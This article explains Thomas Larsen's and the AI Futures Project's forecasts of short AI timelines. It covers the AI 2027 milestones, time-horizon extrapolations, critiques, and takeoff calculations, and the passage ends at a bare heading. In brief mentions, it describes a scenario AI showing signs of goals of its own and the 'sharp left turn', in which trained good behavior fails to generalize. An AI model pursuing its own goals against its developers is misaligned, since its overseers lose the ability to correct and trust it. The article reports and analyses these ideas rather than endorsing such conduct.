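# Thomas Larsen on short AI timelines and the intelligence explosion

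## What Larsen has forecast, and the milestones he uses

Thomas Larsen is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of artificial intelligence. In April 2025 he published the scenario *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In it, AI systems take over AI research and, about a year later, reach superintelligence, far surpassing people at every kind of intellectual task. They get there through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, so progress keeps accelerating. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Takeoff is the period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence, which could last months or decades. Larsen expects AI to automate AI research within a few years and superintelligence to follow quickly.

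Larsen came to forecasting from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. He did that research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and founded the Center for AI Policy, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues' author notes. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists Larsen as the center's former executive director and says it advises policymakers in both American parties.

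Lifland described how the work on the scenario was divided in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the project. Larsen joined around the middle of that year, about nine months before publication. Kokotajlo set the overall vision and contributed much of the narrative, but Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen all worked on every part of the story. Near the end, Lifland focused on the numerical supplements on timelines and takeoff while Larsen did a lot of the remaining drafting. Dean, working part-time, handled the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Larsen therefore shares responsibility for the whole story, but other people did most of the work on the probability estimates that critics usually attack.

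### The five milestones

People often argue about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, but the term has no agreed definition. Larsen and his colleagues use narrower milestones. To see how these differ, suppose an AI company employs 500 software engineers, 200 researchers and the usual lawyers, accountants and salespeople. They all use AI every day and spend part of the day correcting it.

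The scenario's coding milestone was the superhuman coder (SC). FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the timelines supplement, defines it as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and at lower cost. Once the imaginary company has an SC, its researchers still decide which experiments to run, but they no longer wait for the code.

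In December 2025 the team introduced a different coding milestone, the automated coder (AC), along with a quantitative model of timelines and takeoff, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines AC as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The imaginary company could reach AC while its AI was still worse than its best engineer at some tasks, provided that losing the AI would hurt more than losing all 500 engineers. Because SC compares skill task by task, while AC compares the value of the AI with that of the workforce, a forecaster can reasonably give them different dates.

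A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) extends the second kind of comparison to research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. That is a high bar, because those researchers would be much better than the company's own 200. The AI also has to supply research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The company might still keep some of its researchers under this definition, since a mixed team could do better than the AI alone.

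Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues equate it with the ability to automate all white-collar work. This extends automation from the company's engineers to its lawyers, accountants and chief executive, but not to the electricians in its data centers, because the milestone covers only cognitive work.

The last milestone is superintelligence (ASI), which the AI Futures Project defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It covers the same range of tasks as TED-AI and differs only in its margin over the best humans. How large that margin must be to count as "much better" is a matter of judgment. People at the imaginary company might no longer understand why the AI's plans work and would have to judge them by their results.

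AC and SAR both depend on a choice that no real company has to make, because a company can keep both its staff and its AI. Outsiders will have to infer what a company would choose from surveys of employees, spending and the pace of progress, so people could easily disagree about whether a milestone has already passed.

### Why "AGI by 2027" is the wrong summary

In a note added to the scenario's page in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that in April 2025 their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, had been 2027. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Critics and admirers both tend to overlook this and reduce the scenario to a prediction of AGI by 2027.

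The two can be years apart. The figures below are invented, but they have the relevant shape, with a near-term peak and a long tail of later dates.

| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7% | 7% |
| 2027 | 16% | 23% |
| 2028 | 13% | 36% |
| 2029 | 10% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| 2031 | 7% | 61% |
| Some later year, or never | 39% in total | |

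2027 is the mode because no other year has a higher probability. The cumulative probability first passes 50% during 2030, so 2030 is the median. Someone with these beliefs could honestly write a scenario set in 2027 while thinking there is a 77% chance that nothing like it will have happened by the end of that year.

The AI Futures Project explained the long tail in reply to a reader, saying that computing power and the human research workforce will probably grow more slowly in later years. If the milestone does not come during the current boom, each later year brings less progress, and the remaining probability spreads over more years.

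The gap between mode and median also grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. In a lognormal distribution, a standard choice for waiting times that cannot be negative but might be very long, the median equals the mode multiplied by e^(σ²), where σ measures the spread. If the median wait is five years, the most likely wait is about 4.3 years when σ = 0.4 and about 2.6 years when σ = 0.8. Counting from April 2025, a forecaster with the wider distribution has a median in 2030 and a mode in late 2027.

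In 2025, Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, though 2027 remained his mode. Other members of the team, including Larsen, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s, but Alexander gave no separate figure for Larsen. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly.

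The year in the title did encourage the misreading. One of Alexander's reasons for keeping it was that changing it would be annoying. Lifland similarly told AXRP that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. But Alexander's introduction to the scenario was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so careful readers could have seen that the date was uncertain before the November note.

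The term "AGI" also causes confusion because it can refer to different milestones, each with its own date. Even in Alexander's summary of the story, AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence only by early 2028. When AXRP's host asked why superhuman AI would arrive in 2027, Lifland first asked which milestone the host meant.

### The no-slowdown condition

In November 2026 Larsen and his colleagues forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and Lifland and colleagues attached the condition that governments and companies do not deliberately slow AI down substantially. An unconditional forecast also requires an estimate of how likely such a slowdown is. For example, using invented numbers, suppose a forecaster gives SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strong enough to prevent it. The overall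 chance is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%.

The condition covers only "deliberate" delays. If a treaty paused development, the forecast would be left untested, but a delay caused by a crash in AI investment or a shortage of chips would count against it.

This matters especially because Lifland and colleagues are campaigning for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would void their forecast. Larsen had already backed similar policy proposals. The AI Futures Project's blog lists him as a co-author of *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, which the team called the least bad plan it knew of, and of *How to pace the US frontier* in August. If the campaign succeeds and no SAR appears in 2027, that alone won't show whether the forecast was any good.

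*AI 2027* handled the same uncertainty with two endings. In one, the leading company keeps racing, and in the other, it slows down to deal with signs that its AI has goals of its own. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a version with a longer and safer slowdown but could not find political assumptions that made it realistic.

### What Larsen has said in his own name

Larsen has posted for years on LessWrong, a forum for much of the debate about AI risk, and opened a page for short posts there, *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, in November 2022. Some of his older comments bear on takeoff but don't predict when it will begin. In one, he responded to a critic of the "sharp left turn", a hypothesis that an AI's abilities will at some point spread abruptly to new domains but the good behavior it learned in training will not. The critic had argued that this would require a peculiar training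 setup, and Larsen replied that weaker conditions would be enough. He argued that training changes an AI slowly, whereas an AI that reasons and accumulates knowledge as it works can learn much faster, and he found it "totally plausible" that the faster process would outrun the slower one.

Larsen made a second group of comments while he was at the Center for AI Policy, when Meta's Llama 2 was the best openly available model. The center wanted the US government to license the most capable systems, and commenters objected that its threshold would cover harmless ones. Larsen agreed that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. He still wanted the threshold well below the danger level, partly because he thought it plausible that someone could build something dangerous on top of a model only slightly better than Llama 2. He again gave no date or probability.

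In his most technical work from before the scenario, Larsen criticized effective compute, a measure his colleagues now use. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so a new method that gets the same result from half the computation counts as a doubling. In a post he credited mainly to conversations with Lifland, Larsen argued that this adjustment is ambiguous. Its size depends on the benchmark, because some techniques improve performance on practical tasks without changing a model's score at predicting text. It also depends on scale. If an old design stops improving as it grows and a new one keeps improving, the calculated gain from switching can reach a factor of a million even when the real difference in ability is small. Larsen advised AI companies to define their safety thresholds by benchmark scores instead.

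The AI Futures Model nevertheless measures progress in effective compute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead explain that the original version based the effective compute needed for AC on time horizons, the lengths of coding task that AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Using a benchmark answers part of Larsen's complaint, but his point about scale still applies to any extrapolation far beyond today's systems.

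After the scenario came out, Larsen was interviewed on the podcast The Intelligence Horizon, in an episode titled *Thomas Larsen (AI 2027): We have to start preparing for AGI*. According to the episode notes, he thinks superintelligent AI is highly likely within our lifetimes and plausibly only a few years away, and he is pessimistic that anyone will deal with the risks in time. The notes give no percentages for these claims, and "plausibly" could mean anything from a modest chance to an even one.

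### Who signed which forecast

Different people wrote the AI Futures Project's forecasts, and Larsen is not listed as an author on most of the quantitative ones. News reports and critics nevertheless often treat the project as if it had one opinion.

| Date | Forecast | Forecasters or authors | Larsen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, the scenario | Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen, Lifland, Dean | Yes |
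| April 2025 | SC medians in the timelines supplement | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic, FutureSearch | No |
| December 2025 | *AI Futures Model* | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead, Alex Kastner | No |
| April 2026 | *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Halstead | No |
| August 2026 | *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Lifland, Kokotajlo, Halstead | No |
| November 2026 | *Q3.5 Timelines Update* | Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo, Dean, Larsen and one other | Yes |

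In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for AC had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, but neither figure shows what Larsen thought.

In the November update, Lifland and colleagues recall that in August Kokotajlo, "the most bullish of us", gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If "us" includes everyone who signed, Larsen's own estimate was no higher than 50%, and his median for SAR was 2029 or later. Less than three months later, he signed a forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027.

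## How soon AI could automate coding

Larsen's argument starts with coding. If AI can do all the programming at an AI company, researchers can run experiments sooner and more cheaply, and the later steps build on that. The detailed dates for this step come from his colleagues Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), who estimated when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive in *Timelines Forecast*, released alongside the scenario. They used two methods, and FutureSearch applied one of them with its own numbers.

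Both methods rely on time horizons. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), at METR, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. An AI's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. METR's latest figures come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

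### Extending the trend

The simpler method extends the time-horizon trend to the level at which an AI would be an SC. Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in March 2025 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. They estimated how long the tasks would have to be before an AI with the same success rate could replace a company's programmers. Jurkovic's median was six weeks of work, with an 80% range from 16 hours to two years. Lifland's was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

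Lifland put the requirement at about six months for real coding projects. He raised it to ten years for METR's tasks because those tasks are tidier than real work and because METR timed competent newcomers to the code rather than the best engineers at an AI company.

Both forecasters used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and the 3.5 months it had measured since 2024. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic gave these 50%, 40% and 10%. They added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, since an SC must work 30 times as fast as the best engineer. They also subtracted about a month because companies have better models than the public does, and allowed for AI speeding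 up research in the meantime.

The date depends heavily on whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks. Getting from 15 minutes to ten years of work takes about 16 doublings. If each takes 4.5 months, they take 73 months in total and end in the spring of 2031. If the first takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 37 months and end in the spring of 2028.

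### The same calculation with current figures

Suppose an AI could automate coding once its horizon reached 2,000 hours, or one year of full-time work. That is 74 times the current 27 hours, so the horizon has to double about 6.2 times (log₂ 74). At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes 22 months, so AI would be able to automate coding around the end of September 2028.

If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, n doublings take T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), where T is the length of the first doubling. With r = 0.9, the total time falls to 17 months.

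Requiring 80% reliability increases the remaining distance again. Lifland and Jurkovic cite METR's 2025 finding that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the horizon by a factor of five. If that ratio still holds, today's 80% horizon is 5.4 hours, which leaves 8.5 doublings.

| Change in the doubling time | Wait at 50% success | Wait at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 17 months | 21 months |
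| Constant | 22 months | 31 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 29 months | 45 months |

These answers run from April 2028 to August 2030. The length required also matters less than one might expect. At 80% success and a constant doubling time, Jurkovic's six weeks gives a wait of 20 months and Lifland's ten years gives 43 months. Lifland's requirement is more than 80 times as long but adds less than two years, because exponential growth closes large gaps quickly while it lasts.

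Growth had not slowed by November 2026, though there were good reasons to expect it to. A doubling every 3.6 months is still ten times a year, about the rate *METR Time Horizons* reported early in 2026, when it predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and couldn't keep expanding it so fast once it took up a sizable share of their computing power. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in December 2025.

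### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on the other method, benchmarks and gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering tasks such as making a piece of code run faster. The forecasters estimated when an AI would match the best human score for eight hours of work, then listed what such an AI would still lack and how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Their median estimates, in months, were:

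| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The company's own specialized work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Working cheaply and fast enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
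| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months, Jurkovic's to 33 and FutureSearch's to 75. The simulation then shortened the calendar time to account for AI speeding up research as the gaps closed. Lifland guessed that algorithms would improve 8.5 times as fast with an SC as without AI, and Jurkovic guessed 5.5 times.

This step contained a bug, which the forecasters disclosed in December 2025. In their example, an AI halfway to SC should have sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug made the median date about nine months too early.

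The table below gives the April 2025 forecasts for SC, with 80% ranges in parentheses. The last column includes each forecaster's adjustments for anything the models left out.

| Forecaster | Trend extension | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025–2033) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2028 (2026–2040) |
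| FutureSearch | Not used | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

FutureSearch expected AI to handle month-long projects slightly sooner than Lifland and Jurkovic did, but its final date was later because it expected the remaining gaps to take longer to close. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch explained why in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. Lifland and Jurkovic had treated a 20,000-line change to a huge codebase as a longer version of a small change. Schwarz and colleagues thought it was a different kind of task, and that companies might have to create new training data for it. They also expected the cost of running models to fall by a factor of 10 a year rather than 50, and they worried about how teams of AI agents would divide work and communicate.

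Schwarz and Lifland disagreed most about how hard it would be for AI to work without feedback. AI systems learn to code from tests that show immediately whether a program works, and no such test exists for a vague six-month project. Schwarz argued that if people need six months to do or check a task, a company will struggle to train an AI on it in much less time. Lifland thought that an AI able to finish long projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback, though he admitted that performance on easily checked benchmarks had repeatedly improved faster than real-world usefulness.

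Later evidence has not resolved FutureSearch's worry. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR's November tests also included work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Designing evaluations differs from coding from a vague brief, so this is only indirect evidence about the gap. But it suggests that extrapolating from the 27-hour figure gives too early a date unless the required horizon includes a large allowance for messy work.

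### titotal's critique

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, aimed mainly at the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Under that rule, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, regardless of where it starts or what level an SC requires. A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date stayed in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

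titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With only eleven data points, titotal argued, the forecasters' choice of curve was doing most of the work. Other complaints concerned presentation. The supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. A graph that the team had shared as the scenario's prediction did not come from the model at all.

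Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty. They also dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth. They had claimed that companies now release models sooner after training and that correcting for this would make the trend look steeper, but titotal pointed out that the correction would make it look flatter.

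Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary" but defended acceleration. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, so doublings should eventually get easier. This also partly answers the nanosecond test, since someone who starts from a much shorter horizon should give acceleration a lower probability. titotal doubted the premise, because an amateur with tutorials can often manage a week-long job but a year-long one takes experience. AI systems also have fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

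METR's newer figures allow a rough check. The 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would have reached about 22 hours by November 2026. Under the 10% rule, it would have reached about 48. METR measured 27 hours, which is closer to the constant-rate figure. The data so far don't require the steeper curve, but they don't refute Lifland either, because METR has changed its tasks since March 2025 and he expects acceleration mostly at longer horizons.

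The two sides also disagreed about how much to rely on a weak model. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on it. Lifland called it the least bad one available and still considered SC by the end of 2027 a serious possibility. His revised model, finished before the critique appeared, gave that a probability of roughly 25% to 40%, although its medians had moved to 2029 for trend extension and 2030 for benchmarks and gaps. He said the chance was above 10% even with no built-in acceleration.

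### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with one model. It still extended METR's trend, but it also estimated how help from AI and growth in computing power and the workforce would change it. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model gave December 2031 for SC. That was three to five years later than the old trend-extension model, which had given January 2027 with accelerating horizons and September 2028 with a constant doubling time.

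Very little of the five-year difference came from AI progress falling short of expectations. About two years came from expecting AI to help less before it could fully automate coding, partly because the old model left out the fact that software improvements get harder to find. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments use. Changes to other inputs added the last year, including roughly seven months because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected.

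The forecasters' own estimates changed less than the model's. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from AI Futures Project, reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to 2030 in November, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to 2035. For the automated coder (AC), the milestone that replaced SC, Lifland's December median was mid-2032, with an 80% range from mid-2027 to 2085.

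The dispute over whether growth is constant or accelerating continued after the forecasting model changed. Kokotajlo reported that, with his other inputs unchanged, AC would arrive in 2034 if growth were constant, five years later than if it accelerated. With constant growth and the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent AI models, the date was 2030.

By April 2026 he had adopted that doubling time, which was one reason his AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that he also cut the 80% horizon he thought AC required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. It was a judgment about what a horizon means, which no benchmark could have settled. Lifland shortened his doubling time less, from 5.5 months to 4.5, and his median moved to mid-2030.

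### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August the team had concluded that nobody could confidently say which horizon corresponds to AC, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways to estimate AC's date. One is based on AI company revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

They extrapolate uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means AI gives no help. If uplift rises from 1.1 to 1.2, engineers work only 9% faster than before, but the help they get from AI has doubled. If the current uplift is u and uplift minus one doubles every d months, reaching an uplift of U takes d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months.

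Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC arrives around May 2028. The required uplift matters fairly little, since using the full model's median of 32 instead adds less than four months.

The current uplift matters much more, and estimates of it differ widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average estimate of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the wait is 33 months starting from an uplift of 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4.

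For revenue, the team noted that the leading company's annual sales had grown tenfold with every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would earn when it reached AC. They gave revenue less weight than uplift, partly because sales also depend on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

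Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him about the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three by judgment, and the team acknowledged that people can unconsciously choose inputs that confirm what they already think. Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift calculation before setting his own inputs. The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs are consistent with one another, but it is weaker evidence for the date than three independent measurements would be. Halstead trusted the model less than Kokotajlo did. It gave Halstead a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%.

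All the August dates assumed that AI development would go as fast as technically feasible. In November, Lifland and colleagues, now including Larsen, moved their dates forward again because of new evidence about AI's effect on research.

### Larsen's objection to effective compute

Larsen's complaint that effective compute depends on the benchmark and the scale applies to the AI Futures Model, because the model estimates how much effective compute AC requires and when a company will have that much.

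Larsen was criticizing the safety policies of AI companies. He pointed out that OpenAI had promised to run tests whenever effective compute more than doubled but had never defined the term. Anthropic's definition didn't specify which older techniques to use as the baseline or at what scale to make the comparison. When a commenter suggested counting only the computation actually performed, Larsen replied that two models could then have the same count but very different abilities. He agreed that a measure of progress has to give algorithms some credit, but objected that nobody had said how much.

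This hardly matters for a plain extrapolation. If uplift minus one doubles every five months, a forecaster can estimate when AC will arrive without knowing how much effective compute grew in those months. Doubling every estimate of that growth would also double the distance left to AC, so the date would stay the same. In August the team began showing progress on the Epoch index by default and acknowledged that a single figure for training compute was an increasingly doubtful measure of ability.

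Larsen called the share of progress that comes from algorithms ambiguous, and this ambiguity does affect the forecast when growth in computing power and growth in software change at different rates. Suppose AC is 24 months away at the current pace and growth in training compute suddenly halves. If better algorithms supply half of the growth in effective compute, overall progress falls to 75% of its old rate and the wait becomes 32 months. If they supply three quarters, the wait is 27 months.

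In practice, the software share has had little effect on forecast dates for automated coding. When Lifland raised it from 50% to 55% in May 2025, his median dates moved by one month in one model and three in the other. Properly accounting for diminishing returns to research moved them by 13 and 8 months, respectively.

Larsen is willing to use an imperfect measure for policy. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed capping how well companies' models may predict text after their initial training. Larsen supports the idea in *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, although he thinks companies might game the limit. His earlier post criticized the same measure for missing improvements made after that training. That criticism applies more strongly to forecasts of what happens after AI automates research, when software could improve much faster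 than companies can build data centers.

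## How automated research could lead to superintelligence

An AI that writes all of a company's code is still far from superintelligence. Larsen's second premise is that such an AI leads to superintelligence within months or a few years, because AI takes over more and more of the research that produces its successors. *AI 2027* illustrates this with a story, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another of its supplements, provides the numbers behind it.

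### The path in AI 2027

In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional company called OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. By mid-2027, two of its AI systems, Agent-2 and Agent-3, do most of its research, and it progresses ten times as fast as people could manage alone. OpenBrain then creates Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. In the ending where the company keeps racing, it has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a superintelligent AI researcher in November and superintelligence in December.

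SIAR is an extra milestone between SAR and ASI. If the best human researcher is worth three of the company's median researchers, a SIAR is worth about nine of the best, because its lead over the best, measured in doublings, is twice the best's lead over the median. Under the supplement's standard for SAR, the AI must match the best human researcher while working 30 times as fast, and the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that OpenBrain could run the equivalent of 50,000 such researchers on 5% of its computing power.

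### Dividing human work by a multiplier

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long the company's human researchers would need with no help from AI, no new staff and no extra chips. They then divided that time by the progress multiplier, which here means how many times faster software improves with AI than without it. The multiplier rises because each improvement makes the AI a better researcher.

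They thought the step from SC to SAR would probably take people four years. The multiplier starts at 5 and ends at 25. If it rises exponentially as the work gets done, it is about 11 at the halfway point. A gap of G years, with a multiplier that rises from a to b, then takes G × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a) years. For this step, that is 4 × 0.16 / 1.61, or 0.40 years (about 4.8 months). The same formula gives the times for the other two steps.

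| Step | Human-only time | Progress multiplier | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

So 118 years of human research fit into about ten months, mostly because the multiplier rises. If it stayed at 5, the same work would take almost 24 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, their median date for ASI was April 2028, with a range from June 2027 to after 2100. They assumed no growth in training compute, so the late end of that range is later than it would be in practice.

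The 19-year figure depends on the estimate for the previous step. The calculation assumes that, at the 2025 pace, it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and another five to reach SAR. That second step increases total research by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. Going from SAR to SIAR is assumed to take twice as many doublings of total research, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5², to about 34 years, which leaves 19 years of work. If the step to SAR took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60.

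The multipliers also come mostly from judgment and small surveys. For SC, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that coding would become about 100 times faster, then estimated how much that would help a company whose experiments still take time to run. The gains from running smaller experiments, catching bugs early and temporarily giving the most promising team all the chips produced a multiplier of 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave 417 for SAR, which they rejected as too high. They instead used two other methods, which gave 26 and 24.

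They found this agreement surprising, but both methods include the same factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. That factor comes from a survey of eight current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and an error in it would skew both answers in the same direction.

### Why twice the labor gives less than twice the progress

Suppose a company's researchers start working twice as fast but have no more chips than before. They think of experiments and write the code in half the time, but then have to wait for the same machines. They now have half as much computing power for the same amount of work.

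Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that researchers at a leading company would progress at 40% of their usual pace with a tenth of the compute. Their best evidence was a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was 60%. They lowered that figure because work at a leading company uses more compute. If the relationship is smooth, halving the compute cuts the pace to about 76%. Researchers who work twice as fast with the same compute have half as much for each unit of work, so they improve software about 1.5 times as fast. By a similar calculation, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that researchers working 30 times as fast would improve software only seven times as fast.

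Overall AI progress speeds up by even less, since part of it comes from larger training runs. If software and training compute each contribute half, making software progress 1.5 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.25 times as fast.

The distinction matters when someone reports a speedup without saying what has sped up. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November 2026, from METR's report on Anthropic, that AI had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They stressed that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the assumptions above, that overall speedup would require software to improve 2.4 times as fast, and researchers would have to work more than four times as fast to achieve this.

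### Automating research taste

The AI Futures Model, which replaced this method in December 2025, estimates the speedup from its causes instead of assigning a multiplier to each milestone. It divides research into coding, which lets a company run more experiments, and research taste, which lets it learn more from each one. In the model, AI automates coding first, at the automated coder (AC) milestone, and taste later, at SAR.

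The time between AC and SAR depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's research taste already is at AC, and how quickly that taste improves. After SAR, better coding helps less and less because the chips are already in full use. A fast takeoff then usually depends on taste alone. The AI's ability to choose experiments must improve faster than good ideas become harder to find.

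To estimate how quickly taste improves, the AI Futures Project looked at how fast AI systems had passed through the human range on other skills. The resulting estimate made takeoff slower than in the old model. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling of AI's effect on research would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. In the old model, each doubling took roughly 30% less time than the one before. But Lifland's inputs were uncertain, and in 38% of the simulations the doublings still got faster.

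Lifland's model gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance in under three. He raised these by judgment to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Kokotajlo also gave faster takeoffs more probability than the model did, and he trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines. For the 2025 supplement, FutureSearch had separately forecast medians of about seven months from SC to SAR and, if SAR came in 2027, another year to SIAR.

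Larsen and five others signed a takeoff forecast in November 2026, giving a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. They also expect SAR to arrive during 2027, so they consider it quite possible that AI will go from automating AI research to automating all white-collar work in less than a year.

A much simpler model suggests that AI could change a great deal even without such a fast takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with the AI Futures Model's 33, and requires neither fully automated coding nor superhuman taste. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research was late 2032. Most of its simulations still produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. METR published it in February, before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's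 forecast.

### When progress accelerates without more chips

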